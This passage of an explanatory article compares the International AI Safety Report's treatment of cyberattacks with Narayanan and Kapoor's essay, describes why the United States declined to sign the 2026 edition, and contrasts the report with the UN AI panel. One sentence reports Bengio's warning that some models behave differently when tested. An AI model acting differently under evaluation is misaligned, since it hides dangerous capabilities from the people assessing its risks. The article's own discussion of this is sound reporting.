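The cyber section has no forecast of whether attackers or defenders will gain more. A survey of the contributors could have shown whether they disagreed on this or lacked evidence. Bengio and colleagues had a method available, since they worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities for the 2026 edition.

### Narayanan and Kapoor, and Bengio

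Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, was a senior adviser for all three main publications. His Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group for both full editions. In April 2025, they published their own essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which is more optimistic about cyber defence than any edition of the Report.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the balance in their favour, because they can search their own systems and fix flaws before an attacker finds them. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user wants to sell a product or steal passwords. They think the main protection has to come from outside the model, such as from email filters, secure operating systems and well-trained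 staff. They oppose relying on restricted access to AI, partly because restrictions are hard to enforce and leave society fragile when they fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for a company like Mozilla, which can repair its own code and deliver the patch automatically to millions of browsers, but hospitals and many open-source maintainers can't do the same. The two could answer that this is a reason to spend more on repairs and automatic updates, since keeping a model from the public doesn't fix the flaws in a hospital's computers.

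Bengio puts more weight on preparing for bad outcomes before the evidence is complete. When the 2026 edition came out, he said the research showed no slowdown in AI's progress over the previous year, and advised governments and businesses to prepare for every plausible scenario. He also warned that some models behave differently when tested, which makes their risks harder to estimate. If a test misses a dangerous hacking ability, the first clear evidence of it may be an attack. A hospital may need years to replace its old systems, so it can't wait for that evidence before starting.

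The difficulty with this argument is that some precautions, such as strict safeguards on a model, also hamper defenders, as the International AI Safety Report 2026 acknowledges. The report also has a section on making society more resilient, which includes backups and isolating infected parts of a network. Narayanan and Kapoor would have little reason to object to those measures.

The two positions differ most on how much time restricting a model can give defenders, and whether defenders would use it well. Anthropic's Project Glasswing partly supports both. Restricted access gave Mozilla and other partners a head start, but as far as Anthropic knew, most of the flaws reported to open-source projects were still unpatched in November.

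The better-known dispute between AI scientists is about whether AI could threaten human survival. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to the Report, have warned that it could, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has dismissed the idea. LeCun is not among the contributors to any of the three main publications. Someone could agree with him about extinction and still expect AI to cause a large increase in ransomware.

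### Why the United States left the list

The United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce to the Panel for the interim report and the 2025 edition. The July 2025 list of members shows Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department, as the US nominee. The First Key Update still included 30 countries that October, but the 2026 edition lists 29, without the United States.

Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had given feedback on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The published procedures don't require a signature, so the government probably didn't want to be named as a backer of the Report. Bengio said a broader international consensus would have been better.

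The American government has not explained the decision publicly, and the Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked about it. The government may have objected to something in the text or been withdrawing from international agreements more generally. In January 2026, it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. There is no public evidence that the findings on cyberattacks influenced the decision. A dissenting footnote would have shown which statements the government disputed.

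The 2026 edition still drew on American expertise after the decision. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Princeton remained in the writing group, and American AI companies were still among the reviewers.

### How the UN panel handles disagreement

The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations, so none of them speaks for a government. They are jointly responsible for the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026), which represents "a broad consensus among its members", though no member has to endorse every point. Bengio, by contrast, has the final say on the International AI Safety Report.

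The UN panel groups security with systems and environmental effects in a single domain, while the 2026 International AI Safety Report has a separate section on cyberattacks. Both the panel and the report identify a problem with evidence for decision-makers. In the report, Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may choose measures that don't work, but those that wait may leave people unprotected.

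When the UN panel's report came out in July 2026, the Secretary-General told governments "do not wait", according to a United Nations transcript. This was his advice as a political leader, not a finding by the scientists. Bengio helps lead both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, so similar conclusions about hacking would be weaker confirmation than if the two groups were independent.
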